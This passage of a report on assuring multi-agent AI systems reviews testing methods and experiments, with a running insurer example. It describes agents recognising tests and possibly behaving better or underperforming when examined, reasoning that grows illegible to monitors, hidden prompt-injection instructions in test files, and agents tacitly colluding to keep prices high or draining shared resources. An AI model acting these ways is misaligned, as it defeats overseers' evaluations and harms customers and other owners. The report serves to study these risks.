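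Connecting agents multiplies the cases to test. Twenty types of agent make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples. At 3,000 clean runs each, the pairs would need 570,000 runs and the triples 3.42 million, even without varying the order of the agents or the history of their exchanges. The operator can't skip these tests just because every agent passed alone, since agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. It can reduce the number of tests by restricting which agents can connect, since twenty agents in a fixed chain have only 19 handoffs.

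### Testing the assembled system

Reid and colleagues recommend testing all the agents together, in the configuration the operator will use, over many rounds of interaction. The Gradient Institute's report sets out four stages of increasing realism. For the insurer, these might look as follows:

1. In a simple simulation, the agents process invented claims from simulated customers (who have weaknesses of their own as test instruments).
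2. In a sandbox, they work with a sealed copy of the company's real software, and no money moves.
3. In a pilot, they handle a few hundred real claims while staff approve every payment.
4. In full use, the company monitors for known failures and gives staff and customers a way to report new ones.

If one stage's results contradict those of the previous stage, the insurer should find out why before continuing. A good pilot can still be misleading, because staff who check every payment may quietly fix coordination faults that return once the checking stops.

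*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends basing each release decision on measures chosen for the particular use, and counting the constraints an agent breaks along the way as well as its final outcomes. An assessment agent that settles a claim correctly after opening another customer's bank records should fail such a test.

Fault injection makes a test harder by deliberately introducing faults. Reid and colleagues suggest corrupting a message at a handoff, delaying a reply, making an agent unavailable or having two tools return contradictory results, then measuring whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers from it. For example, delaying the confirmation that a claim has arrived could reveal whether the intake agent files the same claim twice, an error missing from the insurer's original list.

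The Gradient Institute gives an example of a fault that spreads in this way. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The last three agents act sensibly on what they receive, so testing each one with correct inputs would find nothing wrong. A tester who inserted the wrong number at the first handoff would see whether any later agent flagged it.

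Fault injection measures what happens after a fault, not how often faults occur. If one delayed confirmation in five leads to a double payment, and delays affect one claim in 1,000, the insurer can expect one double payment in 5,000 claims. The rate of delays has to come from operating records.

Agents can behave differently each time they start from the same point, so each scenario needs repeated runs. The Gradient Institute also advises rewording prompts without changing their meaning, to see whether the group's behaviour shifts. For rare failures, it prefers deliberately stressing the system to thousands of ordinary runs, and an afternoon of well-chosen faults might expose the problem. This preference fits the rule of three, since even four months of simulation without a failure might support only a modest upper bound on the failure rate.

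To allow for the difference between simulation and use, the report suggests multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor, with a larger factor for a less realistic simulation. This doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because multiplying an observed rate of zero still gives zero. An operator can instead multiply the upper bound on the failure rate. With a factor of five, the insurer's 1,500 claims without a failure would support a limit of 1 per cent, and the insurer would need 7,500 such claims to support a limit of one in 500. The factor of five is a judgement, because no formula converts a simulation's realism into a safety factor.

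### A joint test by governments

Government institutes have begun to develop such methods together. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of agents by bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other cybersecurity. The International Network released results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The tested models, which the report does not name, are therefore well behind current ones.

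A test for fraud and leaks ran two models, each as a single agent with simulated tools, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the request was openly harmful. In others, a hostile instruction was hidden in a file or web page that the agent had to read. The rest were innocent but easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

On average across the languages, the larger model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and the smaller one about 23 per cent. These figures are not rates of safe behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or couldn't operate the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks ended in execution failures. Some passes are also doubtful, because agents sometimes copied a hidden instruction as ordinary text, and in those cases the test did not show whether they would have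 resisted it.

The main results come from one run of each model in each language. With 156 tasks, chance alone can move a pass rate near 46 per cent by about eight points in either direction. Seah and colleagues therefore emphasise patterns of behaviour over exact scores and present the exercise as a study of method. South Korea's institute, however, ran one model five times at each of 11 settings of temperature (the amount of randomness in a model's output) and found that temperature had no significant effect on that model's pass rate.

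The methods are still developing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a member of the network, reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the members have completed their first guidance for outside evaluators and will pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance. Singapore's institute has separately published advice on testing whole AI systems instead of models. The joint exercise tested agents one at a time, so it provides no evidence about how they interact.

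### When the model recognises the test

Some agents also seemed to recognise the simulation. One task was to produce a false identity and an application for a US social security number. An agent complied, but described the job as an exercise and warned that such simulations should be used responsibly. In English, Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases for the larger model and five for the smaller. Crude tools explain many of these cases. For example, a simulated search of the code-hosting site GitHub did not accept the site's normal search terms. But in the identity case, the recognition seemed unrelated to the tools.

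An agent that recognises a test can make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. It may treat the setting as a game and do things it would otherwise refuse to do, or it may behave better because it is being examined. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed an incident from one of its own tests in 2026, newer Claude models attacked less often but described the situation as a test more often. Their lower attack rate may reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

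More realistic tools and data help, and Seah and colleagues recommend them partly for this reason. Testers can also count the remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning, but the count is only a minimum, since a cue can affect the model's output without appearing in its reasoning. Reasoning may also become harder to read. Reid and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 (the document describing the model and its tests), which discusses the model's tendency to produce illegible reasoning after training for performance.

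Tests would still differ from real use even if they were better disguised. Reid and colleagues note that even the boundary of a multi-agent system is hard to define for a test, because agents and links come and go. Agents also adapt to one another over time, and running long simulations of many agents repeatedly becomes too expensive, so testers simplify. The simplified test may leave out slow changes that matter, such as a mistaken note in a shared file becoming accepted as fact over several weeks.

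### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models face the same gap with higher stakes. A developer may claim in a safety case that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as finding new ways into a bank's network. Testers try to draw the ability out with better prompts, tools and repeated attempts, a process called elicitation. If they fail, the developer argues that users will probably fail too. Otherwise, the developer needs a different argument, such as that safeguards block the ability or that the model seldom uses it unprompted.

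Evidence about what a model can do tends to carry over to new settings better than evidence about what it usually does. Reid and colleagues observe that an agent's tendencies depend on its surroundings, so the less an operator knows about the conditions of use, the more it has to rely on tests of capability. But a failed attempt shows inability only if the testers tried hard enough to draw out the ability, which is why the government network's guidance covers elicitation. A model that fails a test may later succeed with a new tool, and several agents together may have an ability that each lacks. A model that recognises the test might also perform below its real ability.

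The dispute is about how much confidence a developer can draw from tests in which nothing alarming happened. Feakins and colleagues object to relying on such tests, and the rule of three supports their objection. By that rule, a developer would need 30 million clean runs, all independent and all typical of real use, to show by testing alone that a model causes a severe accident in at most one run in ten million.

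The design evidence that Feakins and colleagues want is harder to supply for a model than for an aircraft engine, because developers understand models far less well. The Gradient Institute describes language models as largely opaque, with no theory that would assure control over them. So tests may be the best evidence available about the model itself, even though they are weak evidence about rare events. Lee and colleagues' demand for continual updating follows from the same difficulty, because a test record loses much of its value when the model changes.

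By contrast, engineers can inspect the software around the model and reason about every case. If ordinary code refuses any payment above A$500, the limit holds whatever plan the model produces. The insurer could then use tests just to show that the model makes no more than one wrong payment per 500 claims, which would keep the average loss to at most A$1 per claim. If the real error rate were ten times higher than the tests suggested, the average loss would still be at most A$10.

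## Experiments with teams of agents under one operator

Tests of an assembled system can show how often it fails, but not whether the same models would fail less often in a different arrangement. Researchers study this through controlled experiments that keep the models, tools and tasks the same and change how the agents work together. In the experiments below, all the agents cooperate and belong to one operator, like the insurer's intake, assessment and payment agents.

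### One agent or a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest of these comparisons in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 configurations, each with one of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, one of five architectures (ways of organising the work) and one of six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks).

The simplest architecture is a single agent. In an independent team, three agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent divides the task among three others, then checks and combines their answers. In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds. A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets the other agents exchange messages directly.

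Every architecture had the same tools, prompts and computing budget, which averaged about 4,800 tokens (small units of text) of reasoning per attempt. Without this control, a team might do better only because it used more computing. The table shows how often a single agent succeeded and the relative change when a team did the work.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralised team |
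|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

The gain of 80.8 per cent was a rise in success from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent of tasks, and the loss of 70.0 per cent was a fall from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3 per cent.

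Judging by the logs, the results may vary so much because some tasks are easier to divide than others. Analysing a company's finances divides naturally, so one agent could read regulatory news while another read the company's filings and a third looked at its operations. Crafting an item in the game Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the stone into place and crafted it. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, which left less of the budget for crafting. On average, centralised teams took 3.8 times as many turns as a single agent.

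The insurer's claims system has both kinds of work: checks of the policy, the weather and signs of fraud can run side by side, but intake, assessment and payment must happen in order. The study therefore gives the insurer some reason to divide the checks among several agents, but no reason to expect that dividing the sequence will make it more accurate. The fixed budget limits this conclusion, because a company that adds agents usually pays for more computing too. The figures for software repair and command-line work are also rough, because they come from only 20 tasks each, and the uncertainty for a single configuration is about 20 percentage points in either direction.

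### Two measures of error

The study's often-cited figures for how much agents multiply errors, 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times with a central coordinator, are not ratios of failed tasks.

The study does contain such a ratio, which it calls the task-level factor:

task-level factor = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate.

Kim, Gu and colleagues put the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The ratio could never have reached 17.2. Single agents failed on 53.4 per cent of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every time would have a ratio of 1/0.534, or 1.87. The average success rates in the paper (which match four of the six benchmarks) imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones, so the coordinator brought the team's failure rate back to roughly that of a single agent.

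The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors. A trace is the log of everything the agents did, and the researchers used the text in these logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. They set the factor at 1.0 for a single agent and estimated it at 7.8 for debating teams and 5.1 for hybrid teams. For each architecture, they used the same value across all six benchmarks. In their statistical analysis, the factor by itself had no detectable effect on success once they accounted for other features of coordination (p = 0.658, where a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of an effect).

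An assurer can treat the trace-level factor as a reason to look for wasted work and unchecked results where agents' outputs are combined, but multiplying a failure rate by it would be a mistake. If the insurer's single agent pays one claim in 500 wrongly, the study does not imply that three independent agents would get 17 in 500 wrong. The task-level factor does concern outcomes, but it comes from benchmarks on which agents failed about half the time and may not hold for a system that rarely fails. The insurer would have to run the same past claims through the single-agent and three-agent designs and compare the errors.

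Centralised teams, in which a coordinator checks the agents' work, did better than independent teams on five of the six benchmarks, but clearly better than a single agent on only one. The checks caught some kinds of mistake. Agents on their own left out necessary context in 15.8 to 25.2 per cent of cases, and a coordinator cut this to 8.3 per cent. Adding more channels between agents did not add protection. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, occurred at a rate of 1.8 per cent in centralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams, which have more channels.

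### How well the results predict

The researchers also fitted an equation to predict a team's success rate. On configurations that they had left out of the fitting, it accounted for about 37% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version, which used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little.

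The equation was better at ranking designs. It identified the best of the five architectures for 87 per cent of the held-out configurations, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. But when the researchers tested it on three newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) doing web research, it wrongly ranked the hybrid team first every time.

Their most practical claim is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the result that passes their strictest statistical check shows only that teams do well on tasks where single agents do well. The term for teams gaining less on such tasks does not pass (p = 0.105). The table also has exceptions, such as command-line work, which the coordinator made worse although single agents succeeded only 34.4 per cent of the time. The threshold is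 still a plausible rule of thumb, and an insurer whose single agent is right on more than 99 per cent of claims should at least ask for evidence before adding agents to improve accuracy.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses logs from seven widely used agent frameworks to study what went wrong inside teams, which success rates do not show. Expert annotators read 150 logs and identified 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and missing or incorrect verification. The annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then applied the list of failure modes to a larger collection of 1,642 logs.

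Misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3 per cent of the labelled failures. In a subset of 210 logs the share was 36.9 per cent, so the evidence supports only a rough figure of about a third. These failures include agents ignoring what another agent has told them, drifting away from the task, or acting on an unclear request without asking about it, as the booking agent did when it bought a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Most of the other failures, such as disobeying instructions or stopping too early, can also occur with a single agent.

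These figures are shares of failures, not failure rates, so a system that fails once a year and one that fails every hour could have the same shares. They also depend on a language model's labels and on the frameworks and older models that the researchers chose. The list still has practical value, because fixes that Cemri and colleagues tried raised success rates by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points, which suggests that at least some of the labels identify real causes.

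Other researchers have since applied the list to newer models. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), the label "incorrect verification" best separated failed runs from successful ones. It appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94 and 50 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap may come from the labelling, since anyone who knows the final answer is wrong has reason to conclude that a check went wrong too. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applied the list to adaptive teams, which can settle into different patterns of collaboration after training.

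*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases. In one, the later stages of a pipeline committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found substantial evidence. In another, pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view. The third did not fit any single category cleanly. This shows that the categories remain useful, but none of these papers gives a new estimate of how much failure comes from miscoordination.

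### Whether later agents repair early mistakes

Many designs rely on a later agent to catch an earlier agent's mistakes. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured how often this works. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked on the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight configurations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions about code, logic and general exam subjects, and recorded the answer after each step.

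Executors and critics corrected a wrong answer in 1.3 to 10.0 per cent of cases and spoiled a correct one in 0.25 to 1.9 per cent. These percentages fit the paper's other results only if they are shares of all questions, including the many that were already right, so the share of early mistakes that these later agents caught is higher than 1.3 to 10.0 per cent.

On the exam questions, when GPT-4o was the planner, 213 of its 526 answers were wrong, but only 84 final answers were. Later agents must therefore have corrected at least 129 of the planner's mistakes, or 61 per cent. When Gemini was the planner, 58 of its 789 answers were wrong, and 57 final answers were, so the later agents reduced the number of wrong answers by only one.

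The difference seems to depend on which models came next. With GPT-4o in all three roles, 60 of 263 final answers were wrong, compared with 24 when Claude and Gemini followed GPT-4o. Gemini was the strongest model in the study, so its critics probably could not answer the questions it missed either. An insurer that adds a critic should therefore test it on the assessment agent's mistakes, because the critic's overall accuracy is weak evidence that it can catch them.

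Barrak also compared a plain pipeline with one that used structured handoffs, in which each agent passed on its answer in a fixed, checked format. Accuracy rose in 17 of 24 comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in two, with changes ranging from −2.3 to +36.2 percentage points. The largest gain, from 61.4 to 97.6 per cent, came when Claude filled all three roles on the code questions.

That gain is weaker evidence for handoffs than it looks, because most of it came before the first handoff. Claude answered 53.5 per cent of the code questions correctly when it worked alone and 96 per cent as the planner in the structured pipeline. The new prompts or the stricter answer format may explain the improvement, but the experiment cannot separate their effects from those of the handoffs. On the logic questions, where Claude's first answers in the pipeline were about as accurate as those it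 gave alone, structure changed the results by between −0.1 and +3.8 points.

The best structured pipelines also beat Gemini alone by at most about one point, while structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model. Structure also has a benefit beyond accuracy, because saving the answer from each step lets an operator trace a mistake to the agent that made it. Barrak could do this automatically because the correct answers were known, but they aren't known when a new claim arrives.

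### Different models, the same mistakes

The earlier calculation with three checkers showed that a majority vote helps little when the checkers' errors share a cause. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar the errors of more than 350 models are. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and over 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

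Models agreed more when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. Accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for operators, who would naturally choose the most accurate models as checkers and hope that using different suppliers made them independent. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

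The insurer needs to know the chance that both models are wrong, which the 60 per cent figure does not measure. Its checkers only approve or reject a payment, so two checkers that are both wrong always agree. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured joint failure directly and found that all 67 models got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong, or 5.2 per cent. Voting could not have corrected those answers, because no model gave the right one.

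A standard statistical model using only the correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of about 2 per cent. Chen also proves that, with three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail. An insurer with three checkers therefore has to count the claims on which all three err, as well as those on which each pair errs.

The question format also mattered. For each of the 130 questions studied from a multiple-choice science test, at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, there were ten that no model answered correctly. With enough models and only four options, at least one model will usually pick the right answer by luck, so multiple-choice tests can make a varied group look safer than it would be on open tasks.

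Simply mixing models often made results worse. In votes among three models of unequal quality, accuracy on hard questions averaged 10 percentage points below that of the best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but the majority did not always choose it, because models that failed picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

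Some evidence favours mixing models. When Chen combined models of similar accuracy, the group did about 2.7 points better than repeated answers from the single best model. On maths problems, where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2 points and could have been chance. In the scaling study, Kim, Gu and colleagues compared mixed teams with teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixing brought an average gain of 2 points in debating teams but an average loss of 12.6 points in centralised ones. Most of the mixed teams paired a strong model with a weak one, which may explain the loss. But a team with a Gemini 2.5 Pro coordinator and GPT-5 agents under it, both strong models at the time, lost 20 points. Mixing seems to help when the members are about equally good, fail on different cases and work in an arrangement that can use their differences, none of which can be established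 from a list of suppliers.

### Following a wrong majority

Agents can also lose any independence they had when they see each other's answers. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) answer 2,500 questions. Each model then received answers from six invented colleagues and could change its own. Models abandoned a correct answer 15.6 per cent of the time when three of the six colleagues were right, and 62.9 per cent of the time when all six gave the same wrong answer.

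Unanimously correct colleagues had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 32.7 to 51.5 per cent. Part of this difference may arise because the questions a model first gets wrong tend to be harder. The models also varied widely. When colleagues were unanimously wrong, Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4 per cent of its correct answers and Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5 per cent.

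In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found much less conformity. The 12 open-weight models they tested adopted the wrong answer of seven unanimous peers in 13.3 per cent of trials, and in 6.7 per cent when the models wrote out their reasoning first. The two experiments used different models, prompts and ways of counting, so neither gives a general rate. Qu and colleagues also found that written reasoning helped when all the peers were wrong, but not reliably in other conditions.

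Labels with no bearing on the answer also changed the results. Soffer and colleagues told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue", and its conformity fell from 13.3 to 4.2 per cent when the wrong majority came from Group Green. Adding one peer with the right answer greatly reduces conformity in people, but it did not reliably do so in the model. Averaged over several kinds of group, conformity rose to 21.4 per cent when a correct peer from another group contradicted the model's own group. An operator therefore can't assume that one dissenting checker will stop other agents from conforming to a wrong majority.

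Models may conform without a real majority. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a single repetition of a wrong answer swayed models 91.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent for one named speaker. Models that switched from a right answer to a wrong one gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.92, so a rule that sends only low-confidence answers to a human would miss most of these cases. If the insurer's agents copy one mistaken note into several customer files, a later agent may treat the copies as confirmation from several sources.

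### What older models and laboratory tasks leave open

Nearly all of these results come from models well behind current ones. Newer models may coordinate better, conform less or make fewer mistakes for a critic to repair. Their mistakes may also be more alike, if errors continue to become more correlated as accuracy rises. In the scaling study's few tests on newer models, independent teams still did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 but slightly better with both Gemini 3 models.

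The tasks differ from a company's work, and using newer models would not remove the differences. Most of the experiments on voting, repair and conformity used questions with one known answer, and the peers in the conformity studies were lines of text written by the researchers. This makes cause and effect clear but does not show how often real agents reach a unanimous wrong answer. The scaling study used richer tasks, but mostly with teams of three or four and without months of accumulated memory, changing software or people trying to cheat the system. An effect measured on a benchmark where half the attempts fail may be much larger or smaller in a claims system that has to be right 499 times in 500.

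The failures that can occur also depend on whether the agents share an operator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the failures listed by Cemri and colleagues with those among agents that have separate owners and private information. Lost conversation history, restarted conversations and repeated steps require a shared process, so they do not occur when each agent keeps its own context. Other failures arise only when agents act for different people, so an experiment with one owner cannot produce them.

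## Experiments with agents that serve different owners

Suppose four agents with four different owners each hold A$1. Each agent either keeps its dollar or puts it into a shared pot, which is doubled and split equally among the owners. If every agent contributes, each owner ends up with A$2. But a contributed dollar returns only 50 cents to that agent's owner, so an agent instructed to earn as much as possible for its owner keeps the dollar. If all four agents follow that instruction, each owner ends up with A$1, half of what they could have had. In a group of 64, a contributed dollar returns only about 3 cents to its owner.

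In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this game, among others, to study AI assistants that act for separate users. When one operator runs all the agents, conflicts between them are easier to resolve, because the operator decides what counts as success and can rewrite any agent's instructions. When the insurer's agent negotiates with a repair firm's agent, both owners want the customer's fridge repaired, but the insurer wants a low price and the repair firm wants a high one. As in any federated or open setting, the insurer can't inspect the repair firm's agent. Each agent may also be following its instructions perfectly, so researchers measure group outcomes, such as the prices people pay or how long a shared resource lasts.

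### Agents on both sides of a market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft. In its larger version, 100 customers' agents ordered restaurant meals or hired contractors from 300 businesses' agents. A customer's agent searched the listings, exchanged messages with businesses, received proposals and paid for one. An order was suitable only if it included every item and amenity the customer wanted, such as outdoor seating. The customer's gain was

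gain = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 for a suitable order and 0 for any other. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If that average is $10, a suitable order at $10 gains the customer $10, and an unsuitable one at the same price loses $10.

When the system gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the maximum total gain. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of search results reduced the gain further. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. They also tended to accept the first proposal that arrived, which gave response speed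 a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

In such a market, a slow business with a better offer would lose sales even though no agent had broken a rule. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the harm from longer lists comes partly from their own experimental design, because early proposals from poorly matched businesses reach an agent that is inclined to accept them. A platform might reduce the problem by holding proposals and delivering them together. However, all the customers and businesses were invented, and the models are now more than a year old.

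Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded on the office messaging system for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one that got an employee the same model of snowboard he already owned. The employees then met to swap the goods.

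Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and for $38, to the same buyer, when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference.

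The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred the bundle Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce.

Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, this is good evidence that the model caused the difference in price. But the only deals that people carried out came from a market where everyone had Opus, so nobody lost money to a stronger agent. The traders were also colleagues who had volunteered, not companies with a reason to exploit each other. Even so, an insurer that judged its negotiating agent by complaints or satisfaction scores could miss a steady loss. A better test would be to have several models negotiate for the same repair and compare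 the prices.

### High prices that nobody asked for

Agents on the same side of a market can harm customers too. Economists call it tacit collusion when competing sellers keep prices high without communicating. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models would do this without any instruction to cooperate.

Two agents each set the price of a different firm's product for 300 rounds. Before each round, an agent saw up to 100 rounds of both firms' prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not exchange messages and had no information indicating that their competitor was a computer.

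In this market the competitive price is 1.47, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. In 42 runs with GPT-4, prices generally settled above the competitive level. They averaged 1.69 when the instructions mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. When the instructions only repeated the importance of profit, prices were higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. Fish and colleagues reran the experiment with the second set of instructions on GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and the price averaged 1.79, or 22 per cent above the competitive level.

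A seller can have a good reason not to undercut. Imagine that two repair firms each earn A$12 a week at a high price and A$8 at the competitive price. A firm that undercuts its rival earns A$18 for one week, after which the rival cuts its price too and both earn A$8 from then on. Let δ be the weight that a firm gives to next week's profit relative to this week's. Keeping the high price pays if

12/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 8δ/(1 − δ).

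Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 12 ≥ 18 − 10δ, so δ must be at least 0.6. A firm that values next week's profit at 90 per cent of this week's keeps its price high, while one that values it at 50 per cent undercuts. The firms can keep prices high without an agreement, as long as they expect a price cut to bring retaliation.

Fish and colleagues found signs of this logic in the agents' notes, where the agents sometimes warned against price wars. To test whether the notes affected prices, they returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with such a warning and had the agent set the next price. Prices rose, so concern about price wars explains at least part of the result.

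The information an agent receives may matter as much as its instructions. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in a market where every customer buys from the cheaper seller, which gives sellers a very strong incentive to undercut each other. Prices stayed high when agents saw the full record of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round. Prices fell almost to the lowest levels available when each agent saw only a summary of its own results and, every 25 rounds, produced a set of probabilities from which software drew its prices.

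To find out why, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market where the two products differed. Prices stayed high when agents produced probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the competitor's prices and summarising the history each had a much larger effect. Each version was run five times and the results varied widely between runs, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its prompt may miss what drives the price.

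Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that high prices depend on sellers being alike. Their agents used the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers varied the number of sellers, the data each agent saw and the period over which it was to maximise profit.

| Sellers in the market | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
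| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with full data on past prices, one with less | 7% |
| One language model, one older trial-and-error algorithm | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of the differences lowered prices, but differences in model size hardly did, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Prices were also higher with three sellers than with two. A regulator therefore can't assume a market is competitive just because its sellers use different models or a third seller has joined.

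The two research groups' results on patience are hard to reconcile. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, two short-sighted agents charged roughly the competitive price. But when Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. Describing patience in a prompt evidently doesn't have the same effect as changing δ in the formula.

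Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing a market between them, which a comparison of their prices might not reveal. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents did this when choosing how much of each of several products to sell.

### Using up a shared resource

Agents with separate owners may also use the same limited resource, such as computing capacity or a public website. Willis and colleagues mention that programs gathering AI training data have already knocked some small code-hosting sites offline by competing to download from them.

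A common test is GovSim, a game in which agents fish from one lake. In a version in *Theory of Scene* (2026), five agents start with 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave each month doubles, up to a limit of 100 tons. They can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, indefinitely. If each takes 12 tons a month, the stock regrows to only 80 tons after the first catch and 40 after the second, and the third catch empties the lake. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the agents can talk between catches. Even so, most groups of models in the original 2024 study failed to preserve the resource.

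Newer models do better in some conditions. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) used a similar game with four agents and a shared pool of money. When all four had equal power, five of the six models in the main comparison kept the pool going for 12 rounds in every run. Borah then let one agent, the "king", move last and take as much of the remainder as it liked. GPT-4o still preserved the pool in all five runs, mostly because its king took little until the final round. The newer GPT-5 failed in all five, and its pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average. Five successes in five independent runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent, but chance does not easily explain so large a difference between the two models.

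Scarcity also caused failures in Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues' *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 each managed one participant's electricity, with instructions to keep its own supply running. They shared an energy reserve that renewed itself and could not communicate with each other. When demand was no higher than the reserve's maximum renewal rate, all three models preserved the reserve. When demand exceeded that rate by 10 or 20 per cent, all three drew too much and later had less electricity for themselves.

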